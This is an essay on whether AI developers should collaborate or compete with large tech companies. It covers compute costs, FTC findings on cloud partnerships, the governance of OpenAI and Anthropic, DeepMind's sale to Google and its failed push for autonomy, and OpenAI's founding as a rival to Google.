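# Collaboration or Competition with Large Companies in Building Beneficial AI

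## The question and the terms in which it is argued

Since 2014, the people who build and fund advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about whether to work with large technology companies or against them. Nearly all of them say they want AI to benefit all of humanity. Some think the most likely way to achieve this is to join or partner with a company such as Google or Microsoft. Others think those companies are the danger, or at least that each needs a serious rival.

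Few small groups can avoid the question, because advanced AI costs far more than they have. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. It needs compute, which is the chips and data centres that train and run those models. Incumbents, the large established companies with money, computing power and customers of their own, either have compute already or can pay for it. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026), said that meeting demand took "compute, distribution, and capital". *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed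 $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than five times the $141 billion it had raised.

Incumbents want something in return for their investment. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, demanded information about the three largest partnerships at the time: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes their terms. The incumbents received equity and some rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also obtained exclusive or preferential treatment, consultation rights, and ways to influence the developer. The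 developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The incumbents also saw technical and financial information that could help them build competing products. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and they warned that not every term applied to every partnership. How much control a developer gives up therefore depends on the contract it signs.

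The stakes seem high to the participants mainly because they expect the next step to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Definitions differ, and OpenAI's describes "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Money has depended on the wording, because OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. This is why TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* notes that OpenAI's governance affects who decides when AGI has arrived.

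### The companies in December 2026

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis runs it, and he co-founded DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, is still privately held. Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, and in November the company reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic, founded by seven people who had left OpenAI, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

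Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, owns a large part of it, and now trains its own models. Amazon rents out computing power, sells its own Nova models, and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, competes with it through his company xAI and has sued it over its change from a nonprofit into a business. His rocket company, SpaceX, also rents out computing power, including to Anthropic. The newsletter The State of AI reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month under a commitment that runs through 2029.

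### What people mean by collaboration and competition

People use "collaboration" for at least four arrangements, which differ widely in how much independence the developer gives up. A developer gives up the most by selling the company outright, as DeepMind's founders did in 2014. Afterwards, their laboratory had only as much independence as its owner was willing to grant.

A developer that takes investment and compute remains a separate company with its own products. The distinction between this and a sale may not last, since FTC staff noted that the partnerships they studied left open the possibility of a full acquisition later.

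Helping a rival or merging with one means giving up at least part of one's own project. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. The rival does not have to be an established company, and the arrangement does not have to involve money.

Sharing safety work requires much less of companies than the other arrangements do. Competitors can test one another's models, or warn each other about a dangerous ability found in one of them, while still competing for customers. Someone can consistently favour this and oppose all the other arrangements, which is one reason why calling for AI companies to "collaborate" without specifying how resolves so little of the disagreement.

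"Competition" is nearly as loose a term, since it can mean challenging an incumbent or racing to be first. Altman and Musk started a rival to an incumbent when they co-founded OpenAI, in large part to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis did, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. But a new company could in principle challenge Google without hurrying, and an incumbent can hurry even when it has no new challenger. The fear about racing is that it becomes a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety work because it expects the others to do the same. Researchers use formal models of racing to try to work out when that would happen.

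Competition can also mean the rivalry that competition law protects. Regulators want companies to compete on price and quality for customers' benefit, and they scrutinize deals that weaken the incentive to do so. An agreement among AI developers to slow down together might be very good for safety and still could expose them to legal risk.

A single company can do several of these things at once, and Anthropic is the clearest case. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses Anthropic's prospectus to describe its position on the day of its listing. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the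 cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale. All three also sell their own models in competition with Claude. Anthropic told investors that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it might not be able to foresee or contain the resulting conflicts of interest. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened its inquiry, said in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

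Microsoft is in much the same position as the incumbent. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft became free to compete directly with OpenAI when the two companies rewrote their agreement. By July, Microsoft was running some features of its apps on its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). Its partnership with OpenAI continued throughout.

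### Who owns a company and who runs it

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors appoint the chief executive. A large company that buys enough shares can therefore take control. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement so that investors can put in money without getting control, and they have used three devices to do it.

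The mildest arrangement is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which its directors must balance against shareholders' returns and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This gives directors legal protection if they put safety before profit, but they decide when to do so, so it matters a good deal who chooses them.

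The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it. The Foundation appoints directors through special governance rights that do not depend on the size of its stake. In October 2025 it held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarises further conditions obtained by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Under these conditions, the directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

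This is strong on paper, but the two boards had almost the same members when the arrangement began, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain, who opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, add that the nonprofit alone can hire directors but shares the right to fire them. The Foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the company's, which gives it a financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed commercially. It holds $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

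Anthropic's shares carry unequal votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which earn the same money as ordinary shares but carry no vote except where the law requires one. Members of the public can buy shares with one vote each, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that those votes seldom matter because the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Another special share entitles the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, to elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, final control of Anthropic rests for now with the people who work there rather than with any incumbent.

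### Three yardsticks

Whether a deal or rivalry is good depends on what one measures. The recurring issues are how safely developers build their systems, how widely power over those systems is shared, and who can decide or veto what a developer does. A change can improve one of these and worsen another. If two careful developers merged, for example, they could stop racing each other and spend longer on testing, but there would be one fewer check on whoever ran the merged company.

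The safety argument for collaboration is that developers who fear being overtaken will take less care, so fewer projects on friendlier terms with each other would be more careful. Advocates of competition answer that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. They argue that a careful developer at the frontier can study the most capable systems and show that safeguards are compatible with commercial success, and that its rivals will then have to match its safeguards. They call this a race to the top.

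Events of 2026 give some support to both views. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company wanted to restrict uses of its models that included mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Axios reported. Rivals then accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, so its restraint did not spread, though its share price in November suggests that the companywas not ruined. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing is more troubling for the competitors' case. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow the pace of development unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. This is one commentator's interpretation of a document written for investors, but it is close to what believers in a race to the bottom would predict of even a well-meaning competitor.

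Advocates of competition have the simpler argument about power. They argue that nobody could effectively check a company that had by far the most capable AI, so there should be several leading companies. Musk had this worry about Google. Advocates of collaboration argue that compute is so expensive that OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have become rivals to Google without incumbents' money, so partnerships have added competitors. When the FTC opened its inquiry, Microsoft argued instead that collaboration between American firms puts the United States ahead in AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US opens antitrust probe on investments by Microsoft in OpenAI*. That may be true, but it has little bearing on how many companies share the lead.

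When the FTC published the staff study, Khan objected that such partnerships can lock developers in, deprive other start-ups of what they need and expose sensitive information. Counting companies makes the case for competition look stronger than it is, because Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Google's Gemini. A new rival also puts a new person in charge. Axios reported that the judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI told the lawyers that quite a few people would probably rather not see "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

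On control, those who favour partnership can point out that two incumbents own 28% of Anthropic and have no vote. They can add that a developer's bargaining position improves as it grows. For example, Microsoft announced an amended agreement under which its licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, dates the change to 27 April 2026 and notes that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google.

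The counterargument is that a supplier can have influence without a vote. Anthropic has warned investors that the cloud companies may put their own need for compute first, or that of other customers, including Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic owes these companies more than $230 billion and earns over two-fifths of its revenue through sales platforms that they and Microsoft run, so it has reason to listen to them whatever voting rights their shares carry.

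## DeepMind sells to Google and seeks independence, 2014 to 2021

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, and they sold it to Google in January 2014. The founders thought that AGI could be dangerous and that understanding the danger made them the right people to build it. They sold the whole company, so they had nothing like Anthropic's unequal voting rights to protect them from Google. Google had made them some promises, and they spent much of the next seven years trying to make those promises irrevocable.

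The main new source on these years is *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book is good evidence of what Hassabis wanted but weaker on quarrels that he and others remember differently.

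### Investors who wanted a say

DeepMind's first major investor was Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm put in £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and one of the best-known people warning about the technology, had introduced Thiel to Hassabis, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 80 interviews.

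Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI. He had been a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009. He then began investing in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He reasoned that these companies would take money from somebody, so it was better for some of their shareholders to worry about safety. He joined DeepMind's board, and his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

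Musk had a similar motive. Over lunch at SpaceX, Hassabis told him that colonising Mars would not save humanity if superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of this. He soon invested in DeepMind, according to Metz and colleagues, to be closer to the people building the technology.

A 1% stake might get an investor a hearing but not a veto, and the investor loses that influence when the company is sold. When Google bought all of DeepMind, Musk made a profit but had no further say in the company. By 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed more generally. He complained to Semafor that the companies he had funded were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem, such as signing an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

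### Why the founders sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when he saw what independence would cost. By late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to invest, partly because DeepMind had become too expensive for him. Around the same time Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students auctioned themselves. DeepMind took part but dropped out early. Google won with a bid of $44 million, nearly twenty times what Thiel's firm had first invested in DeepMind.

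A rich owner could solve this problem and spare Hassabis the fundraising he disliked. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) says the sale gave DeepMind "a parent company that prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. In Mallaby's account, Google's credible promise of compute mattered most. If Google paid for chips and salaries, DeepMind would not need to rush a product to market to survive.

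The sale also fitted Hassabis's larger hope of gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project, to build safe superintelligence. A single project with most of the talent and a comfortable lead would have nobody to race against. The plan was weak because it depended on the other talented and ambitious people in the field accepting his leadership, or at least not starting their own projects.

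It is unclear whether Hassabis had to sell DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised far more money than DeepMind needed in 2014 while remaining separate companies, which suggests that he might have managed without an owner. But they raised it years later, much of it from incumbents, and mostly after language models had begun to look like a business. Hassabis was raising money for a company best known for a program that played Atari games.

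### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

Musk particularly did not want DeepMind to go to Larry Page, who ran Google and was a close friend of his. Page thought that the difference between humans and machines was unimportant and that machines might be the next stage of evolution. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told Hassabis in 2013, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Business Insider summarises. Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to put together the money to buy the company themselves, but their bid never reached DeepMind's board.

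Mallaby describes something closer to a rejection, in which Musk tried to buy DeepMind, Hassabis preferred Google, and Musk was still bitter a year later. On either account, it was doubtful that Musk could have provided as much money as Google without Thiel. He may also have helped cause the sale he was trying to prevent, because he had boasted to Page about his investment in DeepMind.

Accounts differ on when Musk and Page fell out. Fortune (2023), also following Isaacson, reports that they argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2013, shortly before Musk approached Hassabis. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place the final quarrel at Musk's party in July 2015, where Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. They may well have argued more than once. If they stayed friends until 2015, Musk objected to Page's control of AI while he still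 liked Page, so the objection is harder to dismiss as a grudge.

### What Google promised

Metz and colleagues report that the founders set two conditions for any buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept the conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million. (The Guardian's figure of £400 million comes to about the same at the exchange rate of the time, while Business Insider gives $500 million.)

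Tallinn's recollection is similar. He told The Guardian in 2017 that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind took it partly because Google had promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he said he did not know the details of the negotiations. Hassabis told Mallaby that another reason for turning Facebook down was that Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The founders apparently accepted less money to get the ethics and safety conditions, which is fairly good evidence that they were sincere about them.

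The conditions were weaker than they sound. The public learned of the board only through a leak, which *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) attributed to two people familiar with the deal. Google and DeepMind published no terms, so outsiders could not tell who would appoint the board's members or what would happen if Google disagreed with them. The military condition had a clear meaning, but the other applied to AGI technology, which did not exist yet, and somebody would have had to decide when it did. The founders were best placed to insist on either promise, but they now worked for Google.

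### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met for the first time on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Page attended, about a month after the quarrel at the birthday party, and so did LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. DeepMind's leaders told the group about their plans.

There was no second meeting of this kind. Within months Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, Musk partly because he was angry at losing DeepMind to Google. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that he had invited the two men in good faith and that they had used what they heard "to double-cross him". Musk would presumably say that he heard DeepMind's plans and concluded that Google needed a rival.

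To oversee an AGI project, the board needed members who understood the technology and were important enough that Google would listen to them. In 2015, almost everyone who fit that description either worked for a competitor or could afford to start one. The board also had no known power to block anything. If Google had ignored its objections to one of DeepMind's plans, the members could only have resigned or complained in public.

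In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would publish anything about the ethics board. He said that the board was internal, that it was "progressing very well", and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. This is hard to reconcile with the reported conditions of the sale, which included an independent overseer. A year later DeepMind still refused to name the members or confirm that they had officially met. A spokesperson told The Guardian that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that teaching them about the field took a lot of time. Such experts would have been less likely to found a competitor, but they would have depended on DeepMind for most of what they knew about AI.

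The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, defended the delay. He said the board was meant for long-term issues, so setting it up well mattered more than setting it up quickly. He could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to control how the buyer used its inventions. He was right that this was unusual, but his defence only works if the board eventually started overseeing something, and there is no sign that it did.

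DeepMind did better for a while with a second, narrower panel, which reviewed its work with British hospitals. Suleyman promised that its members would have no contracts and no pay, and that they could speak publicly about what they found. The members, who included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Their ability to embarrass the company gave them real but limited power, and they could not keep the panel going. Google was dissolving it by April 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

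In the same month, Google cancelled an eight-member external council it had set up to advise on its AI work as a whole. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council had lasted just over a week amid controversy over some of its members. The circumstances were different, but Google had created both bodies and could end them.

### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders also tried to get a share of formal control. They proposed a nine-member board with three people from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet, and three independent members. They pursued independence in talks code-named Project Mario.

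A majority would have required five of the nine votes, so Alphabet and DeepMind would each have needed two of the three independents to outvote the other. Alphabet, for example, would have needed two independents to agree before releasing a system that DeepMind considered unsafe. Much would therefore have depended on who chose the independents and who could replace them. Still, this arrangement would have transferred much more power than the ethics board did, since Alphabet could have lost a vote.

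Alphabet would have kept two ways of overruling such a board, unless it gave those up as well. As the sole shareholder, it could ordinarily have replaced the directors or changed the board's rules. It also paid for DeepMind's compute, and a board with the power to block a system's release could not have forced Alphabet to fund the next system.

By then, DeepMind's founders were also dealing with different people at Google. Page had wanted DeepMind enough to accept its conditions, but he and his co-founder had become less active in the company. Mallaby describes significant tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who seems to have been less impressed than Google's founders by how far AI could go. Suleyman had pressed harder than DeepMind's other founders for an ethics and safety board. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner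 and Bergen, 2019) reports that DeepMind put him on leave in August 2019 after controversy over some of the projects he had led. A spokeswoman said he was taking time out after ten hectic years. That December he announced he was moving to a policy job at Google.

The later proposals would have changed DeepMind's legal form as well as its board. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists two, a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have given up some of its ownership, and DeepMind's independence would have depended on how much Alphabet kept and what rights came with it. A nonprofit structure could have gone further and left Alphabet with no shares. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), DeepMind's managers wanted the nonprofit structure because they thought that no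 single company should control the kind of powerful AI they were working on.

All of these changes needed Alphabet's consent, which it did not give. In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended years of talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

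Google's refusal is easy to understand. Alphabet had spent billions of dollars on AI, Pichai had called the technology key to the company's future, and Alphabet's directors would have had to explain to shareholders why they were giving away control of it. One could also reasonably object that if it is dangerous for one company to control very powerful AI, it is not obviously safer for a few scientists in London to control it with that company's money. The proposed nine-member board partly met this objection, because the independent members could have outvoted DeepMind too.

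The founders' main difficulty was that they lost most of their bargaining power when they sold. In 2013 Google wanted to buy DeepMind and another buyer was willing to pay more, so the founders could set conditions. After the sale they could do little except threaten to leave, and the better their research went, the more Google had to lose by letting them go.

By leaving Google in 2026, Jeff Dean seems to have got much of what DeepMind's managers had asked for, which was Google's support without Google's ownership. Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, and took several well-known colleagues with him. Google is an investor and will supply the cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial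 interest. It will still depend on Google for compute, and Google has not had to hand over the unit that builds Gemini.

### What Hassabis gained by staying

Hassabis stayed at Google after the talks failed, and he has a respectable case for staying. Google's money let DeepMind work for years on research that did not need to make money. In 2016 its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, beat one of the world's best players, which most researchers had expected to take another decade. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. An independent DeepMind that had to justify itself to investors every year or two might have dropped such projects, though nobody can know this.

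Hassabis also stayed at the frontier of AI development. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched" after OpenAI had taken the lead, with Gemini forcing OpenAI into a "code red" effort to keep up. This counts in favour of the sale for anyone who thinks a safety-minded person should run a leading laboratory.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. DeepMind's leaders looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, and around 2019 they underestimated how much AI would improve from training larger models with more compute. Their freedom from commercial pressure may have let them go longer without correcting this mistake. Tallinn, who has known Hassabis since about 2011 and says he respects him a great deal, told the physicist Stephen Hsu in a 2026 podcast interview that he was pretty sure Hassabis put a lot of effort into navigating Google's "Byzantine"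 internal politics. Tallinn was speaking as an outsider, but the seven years of talks about autonomy also suggest this.

The safety argument rests mostly on slow release. Before ChatGPT, AI companies were generally cautious about releasing new models to the public, and DeepMind could study its systems without turning them into products. But Google lost very little by being cautious in those years, because nobody else was winning customers with a chatbot. Neither reported condition of the sale addressed how quickly Google could release new systems.

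### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby writes that it rushed the release after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar, and that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once the public took to ChatGPT. Google's share price fell 11% in the next three months. In an internal presentation, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. The presentation also set out a fast-track process called the Green Lane, which pushed the staff who checked AI products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard.

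In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that the stated purpose was to "significantly accelerate" progress. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, gaining people and compute but losing most of DeepMind's remaining independence. His language had changed by then. About five months after ChatGPT appeared, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn."

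Project Mario's independent board might have protected DeepMind from competitive pressure without doing much to slow the industry. It could have withheld DeepMind's own systems, but it would have had no authority over Google Brain or over Bard, which Google released before the merger, so Google would probably have raced with whatever it had. The founders' plan had relied on there being one clear leader, and by 2023 several companies were close together.

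The merger also made the promise about military use harder to apply. In 2014 it was fairly clear which technology belonged to DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers from DeepMind and the rest of Google have built the Gemini models together, and in 2026 Google agreed to supply those models to the US military on broad terms.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the unit and reports to Pichai, told staff that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close at hand and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". He has also called for a standards body within the US government to oversee every frontier developer, modelled on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. He appears to have concluded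 that personal influence and outside regulation are more promising than trying again to constrain Google from within. Unlike the boards he asked for between 2014 and 2021, a regulator would also bind Google's competitors, and Google could not dissolve it.

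## OpenAI is founded to compete with Google, 2015 to 2018

Musk had failed to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind, so in 2015 he helped start OpenAI as a competitor. Altman, who then ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds start-ups, proposed the idea to him. Their reasons are unusually well documented because Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit led to the release of years of emails. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts these in order. Each side chose documents that helped its case, but the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, so they are probably better evidence of what the founders believed than anything they said in court.

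### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what they might have at a successful start-up. Hassabis had also been hoping for something like a Manhattan Project, and neither plan would work well alongside the other.

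Even if nobody could prevent AI for ever, when it arrived could depend on how many well-funded groups were trying to build it. This weakens Altman's inference, because he took AI's arrival as given and asked only who should be first. A new group would have to catch up with Google to be first, so the plan involved racing from the start, even though Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and promised to support regulation.

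Google was the obvious rival. Musk testified in 2026 that it had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified that Google was the dominant company in machine learning at the time, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if it won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk's fear had some basis, because Hassabis did want a single elite project with a comfortable lead, but the emails do not show that Hassabis wanted to rule anyone.

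The founders instead wanted to distribute AI widely. In June 2015, Altman wrote that they would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed safest. When OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit, its founders said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and not concentrated in the hands of a few.

Their plans for running the organisation were less democratic. Altman's June email proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He wrote that "the 5 of us would decide" how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. By November the proposed board had changed to Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders, and the bylaws would require the board's consent before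 anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity. Somebody has to make such decisions, and a veto over dangerous releases is more than DeepMind's founders got from Google. But until everyone had access to AI, a few people would hold the power that the founders did not want Google to have.

OpenAI also had less money than it appeared to. Altman and Greg Brockman, who would run it day to day, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this sounded hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, told them to announce $1 billion, and said he would cover whatever others did not give. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI's blog post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024).

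On the day OpenAI was due to launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he asked to raise pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, to $275,000. The most important recruit was Sutskever, one of the two students who had auctioned themselves with Geoffrey Hinton in 2012. Google's leaders tried hard to keep him, and Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever left.

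### Whether openness makes AI safer

Brockman explained the founders' theory of safety in March 2016, when a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI believed in putting the most advanced AI into as many hands as possible. He replied that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could restrain any one that turned out to be malicious. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

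This is a balance-of-power argument, and it depends on the agents being about equal and on defending being about as easy as attacking. If a single group could do irreversible harm, a hundred well-meaning groups with the same ability might be unable to prevent it. The argument works much better against someone who wants to dominate the others, which is the danger the founders associated with Google, than against someone who is careless.

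Musk had already received this objection in January 2016, when someone emailed him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He forwarded the email to his co-founders. The sender's name was hidden in the court release, but a report in The Verge, reposted by Digitpatrox, identified him as Hassabis. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but he could still have been right.

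Sutskever answered within the hour. The blog post that Hassabis had linked to was about a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to respond. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and OpenAI publishes everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware can build the unsafe one. Sutskever accepted the point and wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

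His answer deals with Hassabis's objection but conflicts with Brockman's theory. If OpenAI stopped sharing its science as it approached AGI, there would be no crowd of equally capable agents to check each other when it mattered most. OpenAI would be alone, and everyone else would depend on its board to share the benefits. The founders had some reason to trust a nonprofit more than Google, but their plan now relied on that trust rather than on agents checking each other.

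Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI have argued about whether the founders misled people about this. The founders were fairly candid, though not prominently. Brockman told *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. On a 2017 page about its mission, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private for safety reasons.

### Microsoft offers computers for publicity

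Amazon supplied OpenAI's first computers, and Microsoft wanted to take its place. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, Amazon had been selling OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million, and the contract was up for renewal in September 2016. Altman complained that Amazon had become difficult about the terms, "especially on marketing commits". Microsoft's executives thought that having a famous nonprofit as a customer would create a "halo effect" for Azure, their cloud service.

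Altman sent Musk Microsoft's terms on 16 September. Over three years OpenAI would get computing with a list price of $60 million and pay $10 million for it. If it used less than $10 million worth, it would owe the difference. In return OpenAI would evaluate three Microsoft products, tell Microsoft how to improve them, and "evangelize" them to researchers and developers. It would also promote Azure as its preferred public cloud. The term sheet let OpenAI decide whether to use the products in its research, but gave it no such discretion over promoting them.

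Musk wrote back that the offer made him feel nauseous. He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time with no contract, so that either side could end the arrangement without notice. Altman said he had disliked the same passage and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. He added that his team wanted a contract to be certain that the computers would be available.

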